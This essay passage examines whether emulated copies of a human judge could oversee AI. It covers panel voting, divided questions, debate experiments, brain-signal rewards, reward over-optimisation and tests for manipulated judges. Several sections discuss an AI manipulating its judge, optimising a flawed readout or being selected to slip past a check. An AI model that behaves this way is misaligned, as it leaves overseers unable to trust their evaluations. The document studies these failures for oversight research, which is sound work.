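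When errors overlap this much, a single good judge may be as good as a panel. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries got 89.61% of verdicts right, 0.06 points more than the best judge alone, at three times the cost. The best judge in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* beat the whole panel, because the others mostly added weaker versions of the same opinion. These results give an emulation laboratory a reason to choose its judge carefully before copying anyone. The operators would need trusted examples to do that, and Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes the judges share.

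### Forks who know different things

Averaging uses only what Dagny already knew at eight o'clock, but forks can also learn. Suppose an AI recommends the painkiller that she distrusts because of her brother. One fork spends a week reading the drug trials, another reads hospital reports of side effects, and a third interviews doctors who prescribe it. They then share what they found. If Dagny's distrust comes from one vivid case, the fork who reads the trials may lose it and can explain why to the others in terms they would accept.

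When two biological experts disagree about a drug, an observer can't easily tell whether the cause is the evidence they read or their temperament. Three forks of one emulated person start the week identical, so if they disagree on Friday after reading different things, the cause must be something that happened during the week. The operators could start several forks on each reading list to separate the effect of the reading from noise.

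Forks can't learn from one another what none of them has found out, and a trait they share may mislead them all. If Dagny tends to trust well-written reports, each fork will come back with confident notes from the best-written source on her list.

### Dividing a question

Each fork can also take one part of a question, as the copies in HCH do when they check a 300-page analysis. Researchers have tried this approach, called factored cognition, with biological people to find out whether a group can do complicated thinking when each member sees only a small piece of the problem.

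Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested dividing the evaluation of an argument among several judges, using arguments about film reviews. An expert read a review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive view of gender. The expert then broke the case for the claim into smaller claims, each supported by quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. If the judges found any step doubtful, the whole argument failed.

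The experimenters collected 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than guessing. With arguments of one or two levels, accuracy rose to between 65% and 69% under scoring rules meant to keep false acceptances low. At two levels, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. But the experimenters chose these rules after seeing the data, and with other rules accuracy at two levels fell to 59% or 55%. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps.

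Forks might help with that disagreement. An argument passes only if every step does, so random errors add up. If a judge wrongly rejects a sound step 10% of the time, an argument with four sound steps passes only 66% of the time. If eleven forks decide each step by majority vote and their errors are independent, it passes more than 99% of the time. Using fresh forks of one person for every step would also remove differences between judges in how they use the scale, but would put her bias into every step.

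However, in eight of the nine false acceptances that Ought examined, the judges had failed to notice that an argument lacked a key piece of evidence, which does not look like a random slip. In one case, the claim was that a film followed a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and the review as a whole made this fairly clear, but the clues were spread across several thousand characters and the quotations were limited to about 200. Neither a more careful judge nor a thousand forks could have solved this, because the information was missing from the part of the review they saw.

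Later work has not settled how often this happens. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) mentions an early success in which models summarised whole books by summarising smaller pieces, with human feedback. It also warns that splitting a task can cause new errors when the parts lose context or are not clearly stated. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) treats which tasks can usefully be split, and how to keep their original purpose, as an open problem.

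*FormalJudge* (2026) describes a way to avoid some of these failures when overseeing AI agents. A language model answers only yes-or-no questions about single facts and sees only the part of the record that each question needs. Dafny, a programming language that can check proofs, then combines the answers, so the judge no longer does the step where she might overlook a gap in the logic. The method works only for rules that someone can write as logic, which excludes most questions about whether a film review is favourable or whether a warning to a patient is kind.

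Some parts of a hard question require judgement however finely the question is divided. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much a particular experiment reveals about whether an AI is secretly working against its overseers. Experts may disagree, and a mistake could invalidate any argument that relies on the experiment. Dividing the question still helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but it is not known how often this is true in alignment research. Forks would be most useful where there are many easy parts and most mistakes come from inattention.

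### Arguing opposite sides

Forks could also argue against each other. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI that knows more than its judges. Two AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge decides which answer is right. The hope is that telling a convincing lie is harder than exposing one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments with human and AI judges. When the experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. With human consultants, judges often went wrong because the consultant had hidden the relevant evidence.

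In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on scientific developments that few non-specialists know about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each got three turns of at most 100 words. People who read a debate were right 41% of the time before it and 58% after it, while people who questioned a single adviser went from 51% to 49%. The gain from debate was statistically significant, but some of it may only be a return towards the 50% expected from guessing.

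Combining independent votes improved the results further. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and counted their votes, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave 65%. In a separate condition, small groups also discussed the debate for three to ten minutes, but this gave no further improvement.

The same experiments included panels of AI judges, some made entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. These panels of copies are the closest existing test of what copies do when they confer. Carro and colleagues gave some members of each panel a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. When seven copies discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, but the change was not statistically significant. Seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58% to 64%. Panels of seven copies did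 no better than panels of three, and when three copies had to reach agreement, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

In panels of three copies that did not have to agree, 25% of outnumbered judges changed their answers during the discussion, against 8% of judges in the majority. In panels of seven copies, outnumbered judges who were right gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The experimenters had planted the judges' beliefs, so these results show more about how copies influence one another than about what they know. They still suggest that operators should have forks judge separately and count the votes. Dagny might be particularly quick to accept an argument from someone who thinks just as she does.

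Debate also needs a debater who can see something the judge has missed. Elasky and colleagues had one model answer programming problems or logic puzzles and another copy of it criticise the answer, while a weaker model judged. In three of the five model pairings they tried, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones. The gain came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Debate made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge repeated the critic's objections without checking them. One written critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Because they tested only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat the need for a more discerning critic as a hypothesis.

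A debate between new copies of the same person may achieve little, because a critic copied from the same snapshot as the judge is only as good at spotting errors as the judge is. The operators could create a difference by giving the critic more time. The critic could study a 300-page drug analysis for a week and write a page about its worst flaw, and the judge could then take ten minutes to check that page against the original. The critic would know what the judge already understands and which explanation would persuade her, because a week earlier they were the same person. The critic could also use this knowledge to mislead the judge, so the judge would have to check the claims herself.

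Debate also does not remove shared biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it. It tests deliberate rhetorical tricks in debates with known correct answers. Even trained judges are prone to anchoring (giving too much weight to the first number or claim they meet) and hindsight bias, and an emulated judge would inherit both.

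### How much copying helps with each failure

| Failure | Effect of copying one judge | A more effective or cheaper alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Too few judgements | Large, if emulation is cheap enough | AI judges already offer the volume, but developers have to align them |
| Momentary noise | Large, if the forks vary enough | Different people, who also reduce personal bias |
| Personal bias | None from averaging; perhaps some if forks study different evidence | Forks of several people, or a judge with little bias to begin with |
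| Shared bias | None from averaging; debate between forks might correct some cases | Testing judges on questions with known answers |
| Answers too hard to judge | Moderate where the question splits into easier parts or one fork has time to study it | Outside experts, where any exist |
| Manipulation | Little, and possibly harmful | A varied group of judges |

The last row follows from the same arithmetic as the others. An answer that exploits one of Dagny's weaknesses would probably work on most of her forks, so a vote among a million of them could approve it by a large majority. Different people would at least have different weaknesses. Forks could help detect manipulation if the operators showed them different material, such as different summaries of the same plan, and looked for where their answers diverge.

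## Can recorded brain states tell an AI what a person values?

Averaging many forks of a judge does not remove her biases. A recording of her brain might help if it held some trace of what she values that is separate from what she says. Dagny, the emulated pharmacist, marks down every answer that recommends a certain painkiller. Perhaps some part of her brain still registers that a few of those answers are good. If developers could find that part, they could train the AI on its activity instead of her stated choice.

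Since no emulated human exists to record, the evidence comes from people in brain scanners, AI systems trained on faint brain signals, and mathematics.

### From a recording to a reward

The operators start a fork of Dagny and show her an outcome, for example an answer together with an account of what the patient did after reading it. While she thinks about it, the computer logs her neurons. A formula turns the log into one number, the readout. After many thousands of such recordings, the developers train a reward model to predict the readout from the text alone, by making the average of

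(predicted readout − actual readout)²

as small as possible. They then optimise the AI against the reward model, as they would with ordinary human choices.

Recorded brain states are attractive partly because they could carry more information than behaviour does. When a person picks the better of two answers, the choice gives developers at most one bit. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, cites estimates that speech conveys about 39 bits a second and many other kinds of behaviour at most about 10. Brain-computer interfaces rarely do better. Electrodes that decode handwriting or speech manage roughly 7 to 13 bits a second, and headbands that measure blood flow with infrared light manage less than 0.1. The roadmap therefore recommends collecting brain data only where behaviour can't supply the information, or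 where a bit of brain data costs less than a bit of behaviour. An emulation would remove the limit on recording, because its log is complete and has no measurement noise.

The hard part is finding the formula that turns recordings into numbers. Developers could base it on a signal that neuroscientists already associate with value, or they could train a decoder, a model that learns the conversion from examples. But a decoder needs recordings labeled with the right numbers. If those labels come from Dagny's own choices, the decoder will learn to predict her choices, including the ones driven by her grudge against the painkiller.

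### Signals that can disagree

Neuroscientists know most about the neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from rewards. These neurons signal surprise more than reward. In the standard model, their activity follows the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V(s) is the future reward the brain expected a moment ago, V(s′) is what it expects now, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts future reward. If Dagny expects an excellent answer and gets one, δ is about zero, but if she expects a terrible answer and gets a mediocre one, δ is positive. A reward model trained on δ would therefore favour an AI that keeps her expectations low.

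With a full recording, the operators might also find where her brain stores its expectations, and then solve for the reward:

r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

Mineault and colleagues suggest something similar with laboratory recordings. They warn that dopamine neurons don't all carry the same signal, and that their signals depend on the animal's internal state and change over time.

Even an exact reward function r might not capture what Dagny values. The roadmap describes the brain's reward as a bundle of drives, including food, sleep, affection and social recognition, many of which fade once satisfied. A readout from a snapshot taken before lunch would differ from one taken after it. But the reward system can also learn standards. A young songbird memorises its tutor's song, and its dopamine neurons then fire in bursts when its own singing sounds better than expected. Dagny's professional standards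 might feed into her reward system in a similar way.

Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, reflects a person's considered choices more closely. This region seems to combine a first emotional reaction with memories, risks and other circumstances, so the result is more personal than the reaction alone.

Neither signal is the same as reflective approval, which is what Dagny would endorse after thinking about the case and her own reactions to it. No known brain region holds this approval, and it may not exist anywhere in her brain until she has done the thinking. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, suggest dividing human values into reward systems common to all mammals, human elaborations of these such as storytelling and gift giving, and the products of deliberation and culture. A dopamine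 readout would probably capture the mammalian reward systems best and the products of deliberation and culture worst.

Suppose a customer asks whether his new tablets could be making him tired. One answer opens with a good joke and tells him not to worry, and the other is dull but tells him to have his kidneys checked. Dagny's dopamine neurons might respond more strongly to the joke, while her prefrontal activity might show no clear preference, since she likes to keep customers calm. After five minutes' thought, she would approve only the dull answer. Training an AI on her dopamine signal would therefore make it funnier, rather than teach it to give the answer she would approve.

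### Scans that outpredicted choices

In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned the brains of 30 people while they decided whether to fund 36 documentary films raising money on Kickstarter. Each person had $5 to spend, and one of their decisions, chosen at random, was carried out. Weeks later, 18 of the films had reached their funding targets.

The volunteers' choices and ratings, averaged for each film, did not help forecast which films would do well. A model based on them was right 52.9% of the time, which is not statistically different from guessing. A model based on activity in a few chosen brain regions was right 59.1% of the time, and one based on the whole brain was right 67% of the time. The forecast depended mainly on the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that responds when people anticipate something good. Activity in the medial prefrontal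 cortex helped predict what the person in the scanner would choose, but not how the film would do.

In a repeat with 32 people and 36 films, predictions of which films would succeed were right 55.8% of the time when based on behaviour and 61.1% when based on activity in the chosen brain regions. Genevsky and colleagues compared these figures with a chance level of 50%. But only 14 of the films succeeded, so predicting failure every time would also have been right 61.1% of the time. The better evidence is that accumbens activity was again higher for the films that later succeeded.

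The same experiment is discouraging for reading one person's values from brain scans. Volunteers' ratings predicted their own choices correctly 86.4% of the time, compared with 57.8% for activity in the chosen brain regions. Combining the two gave 85.7%, so the scan added nothing. The volunteers gave their ratings after choosing, which probably made the ratings match better. Still, a gap of nearly 30 points suggests that, with current scanners, asking people is a much better way to learn what they will choose.

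Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, explain why the brain data forecast the crowd. They write the value of an option to a person as

U = shared value + individual value

and propose that the accumbens mostly reflects the shared part, while prefrontal activity and the final choice mix in the individual part. They tested this on two sets of scans by showing the same films or videos to new internet samples of 2,956 and 992 people. In the film experiment, the scanned volunteers' choices forecast those of the quarter of the internet sample most like them in age, income and so on, but not those of the quarter least like them. Accumbens activity forecast both about equally well. It was also more alike from one volunteer to the next than prefrontal activity was, with correlations of 0.44 against 0.27.

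If they are right, an accumbens readout could help with personal bias, since Dagny's grudge belongs to her individual part. It would not help with shared bias, and might make it worse, because the signal tracks what appeals to nearly everyone, and a film can be popular on Kickstarter without being good. An AI trained to score well on this readout would learn to write answers that most people find attractive at first sight, which developers already struggle to prevent.

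*Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data* reports a similar result for investment pitches. A measure of electrical activity in viewers' brains had a correlation of 0.66 with the money each entrepreneur raised, compared with 0.46 for the viewers' own predictions. The reported significance levels imply only about 14 pitches, too few to be confident that the brain measure was the better predictor.

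### AI systems trained on brain signals

Researchers at Tufts University have tried something closer to the proposed method. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) used an infrared headband to record blood flow in the brains of 25 people as they watched or steered a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. They then tested whether decoders could use these recordings to classify how well the computer or person was playing. The average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 67% for telling good play from bad and 46% for three grades of play. Decoders trained on other people worked poorly until the researchers added a little data from the new person. Emulations forked from one snapshot would avoid that problem because they all start with the same brain, so one decoder would fit them all.

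In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), the group used the recordings from 21 people to train the simulated arm to pick up a cube and put it in a given place. They used the decoder's output to adjust the reward, the estimate of how good each action is in each situation, and the order in which the algorithm revisits past experience. Adjusting the estimates helped most, and adjusting the order helped a little. Adjusting the reward, which is what an emulation readout would do, made little or no difference.

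The brain signal seems to have caused the gains, because they shrank when the researchers deliberately corrupted the decoder's output. But a computer calculated the labels for training the decoders by comparing each action with what near-optimal programs would have done, without using the volunteers' opinions. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may not match what the volunteers thought. The robot therefore learned from a weaker version of feedback that the computer could already calculate. Nobody could calculate such labels for the questions on which developers most want Dagny's judgement.

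Other researchers have tuned existing AI models on brain recordings. The roadmap describes speech models that improved at recognising speech and sentence types after training on fMRI scans of people listening to stories. An attempt to tune large language models on scans of people making moral decisions found no benefit, possibly because there was too little data. Mineault and colleagues had seen no clear case of brain data improving a model in a way directly relevant to safety. They think this would take at least tens of hours of recording per person, and ideally hundreds. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and proposes training large models directly on human brain data. Recording enough hours would be easy with emulations, since 200 forks running at normal speed could supply 200 hours of data in an hour.

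### Working out what the brain is trying to do

A more ambitious idea is to find the brain's loss functions, the quantities its learning reduces, and give suitable ones to an AI. Developers could leave out those behind aggression or the pursuit of power.

Neuroscientists already train artificial networks on different tasks and check which network's internal activity best predicts the activity of a brain. If only one loss function gave a good match, it would be a plausible candidate for the brain's own, but in practice too many do. The roadmap cites a study of people who spoke only English and listened to podcasts. A network trained to predict the next word matched their brain activity no better than one trained to translate German into English. Scores on a standard comparison of this kind for vision have barely moved in six years. Mineault and colleagues conclude that the available data cannot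 determine the brain's objectives.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose work the roadmap summarises, argues that about 96% of the brain learns from scratch during life, and that what an adult brain has learned is too complicated to decipher. He would instead study the innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem that shape this learning, particularly those behind social and moral intuitions, then edit them and build them into AI. An emulation of an adult would contain the circuits for these drives, so it could help. But this programme is about how people come to have values. It would produce a newly raised AI with humanlike drives, and developers could not count on it to share Dagny's opinions about medicines.

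Emulation would relieve the shortage of brain data, but matching brain states to values could still be a problem. Several different objectives might have produced the same adult, and a complete record of that adult's brain would not necessarily show which one did.

### Preferences and errors look the same from outside

Behaviour raises the same problem in a form that can be proved. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an AI that knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They split the person into a reward function R, which says how much she wants each thing, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all her skill, bias and forgetfulness. The AI knows her behaviour π, and has to find p and R such that

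p(R) = π

For any R at all, some planner fits. Suppose Dagny always prefers reassuring answers to accurate ones. These four accounts predict exactly the same choices:

| Her planner | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Chooses sensibly, but mistakes reassurance for accuracy | Accurate advice |
| Does whatever she wants most at that moment | To make exactly the choices she makes |
| Does whatever she wants least at that moment | To avoid exactly the choices she makes |
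| Ignores her wants and follows a fixed list | Nothing |

Watching the person for longer can't help, because the AI already knows all her choices. Whatever the AI does on her behalf will be at least half as bad as the worst it could have done, according to some reward function that fits all the evidence.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, which is how scientists often break this kind of tie, fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. From any pair that fits, a short piece of code can compute Dagny's choices, and a few more lines can turn those choices into any of the last three rows. So those rows are about as simple as any explanation can be. The sensible account takes much more code, because it has to include the size of each of her biases in each situation. For example,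 people's bids for goods shift when they first see an irrelevant number, and the shift seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing the signs in the sensible account also produces an equally simple one, in which she wants the opposite of what she actually wants and is very bad at getting it.

People nonetheless judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people could not have learned these beliefs from observation alone. They call the beliefs normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, with plenty of data, will be enough to work out the rest.

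### Does looking inside help?

Their proof treats a person as a list of situations and actions. Different mechanisms can produce the same actions, and recordings from an emulation can help distinguish them, which should rule out some of the table. If the recording shows Dagny's brain imagining the patient's reaction to each answer and comparing the results before she chooses, she isn't following a fixed list. Mineault and colleagues also expect brain data to ease the problem, but they don't claim that it would solve it.

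Other rows are harder to exclude. Suppose some group of neurons is more active for the answers she picks. An observer can call this activity "wanting" and say that she picks what she wants most, or call it "loathing" and say that she picks what she loathes most. Both descriptions fit the recording. We favour the first because we assume that people broadly try to get what they want, which is an excellent assumption but did not come from the recording.

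Cases where people would disagree are more troublesome. The recording might show that reading the painkiller's name revives Dagny's memory of her brother's reaction, and that this lowers her rating of the answer. The operators could suppress the memory in one fork and watch the distrust disappear. They would then know how the distrust works, but not whether it was a mistake, because a doctor who had seen the same rare reaction twice might say the memory had taught Dagny something true.

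June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is the most detailed attempt to work out a person's values from their brain. It is a formal goal function for an AI, written in code, and it assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. Ku thought brain emulations would probably also serve as the brain models.

1. The AI looks for the decision algorithm that a brain implements. The algorithm must have the same causal structure as the brain's own processes and compress its behaviour well, and among the candidates the AI prefers those that make the person come out coherent and rational.
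2. It works out what the person's thoughts refer to. The simplest thoughts refer to the person's own sensations, and others build on these, such as "the cause of this sensation".
3. It identifies the person's higher-order criteria, the standards by which she decides what to value and how to decide.
4. It simulates many ways her thinking could continue. It gives more weight to those that satisfy her criteria better, and less to those in which her values changed for unrelated reasons such as noise or mere association.
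5. It combines the values that result from different people into one ranking of possible worlds.

On this account, Dagny's distrust of the painkiller is an error if it would fail her own standards for forming beliefs. This is a better answer than we could get from a dopamine readout, and it is close to reflective approval.

Ku's proposal escapes Armstrong and Mindermann's result by making assumptions of the kind they said were necessary. Preferring algorithms that make the person rational rules out the reading that Dagny always does what she wants least. Requiring the algorithm to match the brain's causal structure rules out planners that don't correspond to anything in her brain. Ku's contribution is to state these assumptions precisely enough for others to challenge them.

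One critic pointed out that an observer who could predict every neuron would not need to mention wants or beliefs, so describing a brain in those terms is already a choice, and people would want the AI to make it by their standards. Another asked how to tell a distortion from a value, since what one person calls a bias another may call a taste. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's higher-order criteria. This moves the difficulty to those criteria, which are presumably as messy as the rest of the brain. Ku considered inferring values from brain states safer than Christiano's 2012 proposal to simulate a whole person and trust her conclusions, because the simulation would include all her biases.

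Nobody can run the calculation, because it requires a brain's response to every possible input, so a practical readout could only approximate it. One possible approximation would use two forks started from the same snapshot. The operators could record one while she reads an answer for the first time, give the other a week to study the same answer, and train a decoder to predict the second fork's verdict from the first fork's recording. Whether this would work better than asking the first fork depends on whether her brain registers doubts that she doesn't express. The second fork's verdict would also still contain any error that a week of study doesn't correct.

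### What happens when the AI optimises a readout

Any practical readout will be partly wrong. Suppose that for each answer

readout = V + X

where V is how much Dagny really values the answer and X is an unrelated part, such as her amusement at the joke. Measure both from an average of zero. Developers who pick answers with high readouts want to know how much of the gain is V.

If the value V and the unrelated part of the readout X are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, they are statistically interchangeable, so on average half of any gain in the readout is real. In general, the real share is var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)), which is a quarter when X has three times the variance of V. Most of the gain is then not real, but more optimisation still always brings more real value on average.

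The result changes if X has heavier tails than V, meaning that extreme values of X are much less rare. Let V be normal with variance 1, and let X also have variance 1 but a probability density proportional to 1/(1 + x²)². Extreme values of this X become rarer only as a power of their size, whereas those of a normal quantity become rarer exponentially. The average real value of answers with a given readout is then:

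| Readout | Real value if X is normal | Real value if X is heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

At high readouts, the values in the heavy-tailed column are about 4 divided by the readout, so they approach zero as the readout grows. An answer with a readout of 20 is almost certainly an ordinary answer that happens to produce an extreme X, because a V of 20 practically never occurs. Optimisers reach these high readouts quickly. Among 5,000 random answers, the one with the highest readout would typically have a readout of 11 or 12 and a real value below 0.4. If X were normal, the real value of the top answer would be about 2.6.

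In the top row, where the readout is 2, the heavy-tailed signal is slightly better than the normal one. A laboratory that tested it by comparing ordinary answers would find that it worked well, and would learn of the problem only after optimising hard.

A readout taken directly from Dagny's brain has a ceiling because neurons can't fire arbitrarily fast, but the reward model trained to predict that readout has no such limit. It may assign huge scores to strange answers unlike any she has read, and the AI will find them. The operators could limit this by showing new answers to fresh forks as training goes on and recording again. That corrects errors in the reward model's predictions, but it doesn't help where the readout itself is a poor measure of value. The roadmap mentions an example of this second problem. Food keeps rewarding people after they have eaten enough, and some researchers blame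 the obesity epidemic on this, combined with cheap food that is exceptionally pleasant to eat. Food companies optimised against a brain signal without setting out to exploit it.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured over-optimisation in ordinary reward models. They used a large reward model in place of the human judge and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Making the small models larger or training them on more data delayed the fall. The usual penalty for drifting away from the original language model did no better than stopping early.

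In 2024, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved that the drift penalty lets real value grow when errors are independent and light-tailed. When errors are heavy-tailed, an AI can get an enormous reward with very little drift and almost no gain in value. The reward models they tested seemed to have light tails. This is reassuring about current systems, but nobody has measured the tails of a brain readout.

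Using several different signals may help. In tests by Chen and colleagues, automated researchers found methods that generalised better when they had to improve results on several benchmarks instead of one. Developers could require an answer to score well on accumbens activity, prefrontal activity and a decoder of reflective verdicts. A joke could then no longer pass on one signal alone, though skilful enough flattery might still score well on all three.

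### Training on a readout or checking with it

Developers could also keep the readout out of training altogether. They would train the AI on Dagny's stated choices as usual, and compare those choices with the readout to find the ones that deserve a second look. Write her stated judgement as V + B, where B is her bias, and the readout as V + X. Then

stated judgement − readout = B − X

Subtracting the readout from the emulated pharmacist's judgement cancels the real value, so a large difference means that either her judgement or the readout is wrong. The operators can ask a rested fork of her, or a different pharmacist, to find out which.

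A weak readout can still help choose which judgements to review. Suppose Dagny gets 500 of 10,000 judgements wrong, and the readout disagrees with 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the sound ones. It would flag 1,250 judgements, and reviewing them would catch 300 mistakes, while reviewing 1,250 at random would catch about 62. These figures are invented, but a moderately informative signal would be enough to produce them. Using the same readout as a training signal would push the AI to search for answers on which the readout fails.

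The cancellation also limits the check, because an error that affects the stated judgement and the readout equally disappears from the difference along with the value. If a charming answer wins Dagny's vote and also excites her accumbens, the check won't flag it. A check based on early emotional reactions would miss many cases where an AI manipulates its judge, because manipulation often works through those reactions. A decoder trained on the verdicts of forks who had a week to think would share fewer errors with her quick judgements, so it would be a better check.

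Developers can also turn a check into a training signal without meaning to. If they discard every AI whose answers cause too many disagreements and train another until one passes, they are selecting for AIs that pass, including some that have learned to raise the readout and win her vote together. Choosing among ten AIs this way applies very little selection pressure compared with millions of training steps, and at that level even the heavy-tailed readout in the table still worked. To keep the pressure low, the developers would have to limit how often they use the check to reject an AI. They would also have to set aside some recordings and not use them for any decision until the end.

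## Does testing restorable copies protect a judge from manipulation?

A check based on Dagny's brain signals misses any manipulation that changes the signals and her verdict together. Operators could also look for manipulation by comparing a fork who has talked to the AI with one who hasn't. This requires only a snapshot they can run repeatedly, not a theory of which neurons carry her values. But anyone who steals the snapshot can also run it repeatedly to find out what would persuade her.

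### With and without the conversation

In the earlier example, the AI spent an afternoon talking Dagny into approving a dose that she would have rejected at breakfast. To measure what the conversation did to her, the operators need two numbers:

effect = her judgement after the conversation − her judgement without it

A biological pharmacist can supply only one of the two numbers. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Asking her in the morning and again in the evening doesn't supply the missing number, because by evening she is also tired and may not want to contradict herself. Medical researchers sometimes run a crossover trial, in which each patient takes a drug for a month, waits until it has left the body, and then takes a placebo for a month. The effect of an argument doesn't wear off as reliably, and a pharmacist would recognise the argument if she heard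 it again.

The operators can instead start two forks of Dagny from the eight o'clock snapshot. One talks to the AI about the dose for three hours. The other talks to it about gardening for three hours, so that both are equally tired. Both then judge the dose. The difference between their judgements still isn't exactly the effect of discussing the dose with the AI, because each fork also picks up unrelated momentary noise once their days diverge. The operators therefore have to repeat the comparison with many pairs.

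How many pairs they need depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the conversation shifts judgements by 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average pharmacist to about the 58th percentile of her colleagues. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. With biological pharmacists in two random groups, the standard formula gives

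people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. The trial needs 784 pharmacists.

Two forks of Dagny share her personal bias, so it cancels when the operators subtract one judgement from the other, and only the momentary noise remains. Noise made up half of the variance between people in the earlier worked example and about a third among the casino players, so 40% is a fair guess:

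fork pairs = 2 × 0.4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 157

That is 314 forks, or 131 pairs if noise is a third of the variance and 196 if it is half. The saving is useful but modest.

The trials also differ in that the one with 784 pharmacists measures the conversation's average effect on pharmacists, while the one with 314 forks measures its effect on Dagny. If the effect averages 0.2 but varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.2, about one person in six is unmoved or moves the other way, and the first trial can't determine whether Dagny is one of them. The second trial can, but 10,000 more forks of her would reveal nothing about her colleagues. Operators who use a million forks of Dagny as overseers mostly need to know the effect on her. They would need the average effect if they planned to consult other people whenever Dagny seemed unreliable.

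### People who experiment on themselves

Holden Karnofsky described experiments like these in Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*. He thinks social science has advanced more slowly than physics or biology mainly because experiments on people are so hard to run. An emulated person who wondered whether to take up meditation could have a copy try it for several years, perhaps at high speed. If the copy liked the results, she could meditate for several years herself, so that all her later copies would start with the benefits.

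Karnofsky also suggests using copies to find biases. Each copy would hear the same arguments delivered in a different way, or by speakers of a different apparent race or sex. If the copies reached different conclusions, the original would learn which irrelevant details affected her and could try to correct for them. He expects that people might have to do this even if they didn't want to, because others would ask for evidence of how biased they were. A copy might cooperate because she shares the original's curiosity, gets a pleasant virtual retirement in return, or sees the two of them as the same person. Karnofsky warns that the same techniques would allow enormous abuse if nobody protected informed consent.

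Dagny would agree before the bias experiment that the speaker's sex shouldn't affect her view of a drug, so she has a standard for judging the result. The meditation experiment has no such standard, because meditation has changed the copy who reports that it is worthwhile. A copy who had spent three years in a cult might recommend the cult just as warmly. Likewise, a copy whom the AI has successfully manipulated will say that the conversation was illuminating.

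### Judges who start fresh every time

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* describes a scheme that deals with part of this problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that written rules can't hold an institution to its original goals for very long periods. People today, for example, can't work out what the writers of the Bible would have thought about a dilemma created by a new technology. The institution could instead store whole minds, either emulations or designed AI, and ask them about such dilemmas.

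1. The institution saves one or more trusted minds as its judges.
2. When an unclear or important case comes up, it starts the judges afresh, so that nothing they saw in earlier cases can have changed their values.
3. It tells them only what they need to know to decide the case. Each copy gets a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order.
4. The copies discuss which summaries are fair to give to further copies, and compare their conclusions.
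5. Copies who know less check copies who know more, by questioning them or reading summaries of their reasoning.
6. Where mistakes are effectively random, the institution takes a majority vote among many copies with slightly different backgrounds.

Experts who work on one subject for a long time can't be reset every day, so copies who have spent much less time on it would supervise them and approve each new idea. These supervisors could miss many mistakes and still prevent a disaster.

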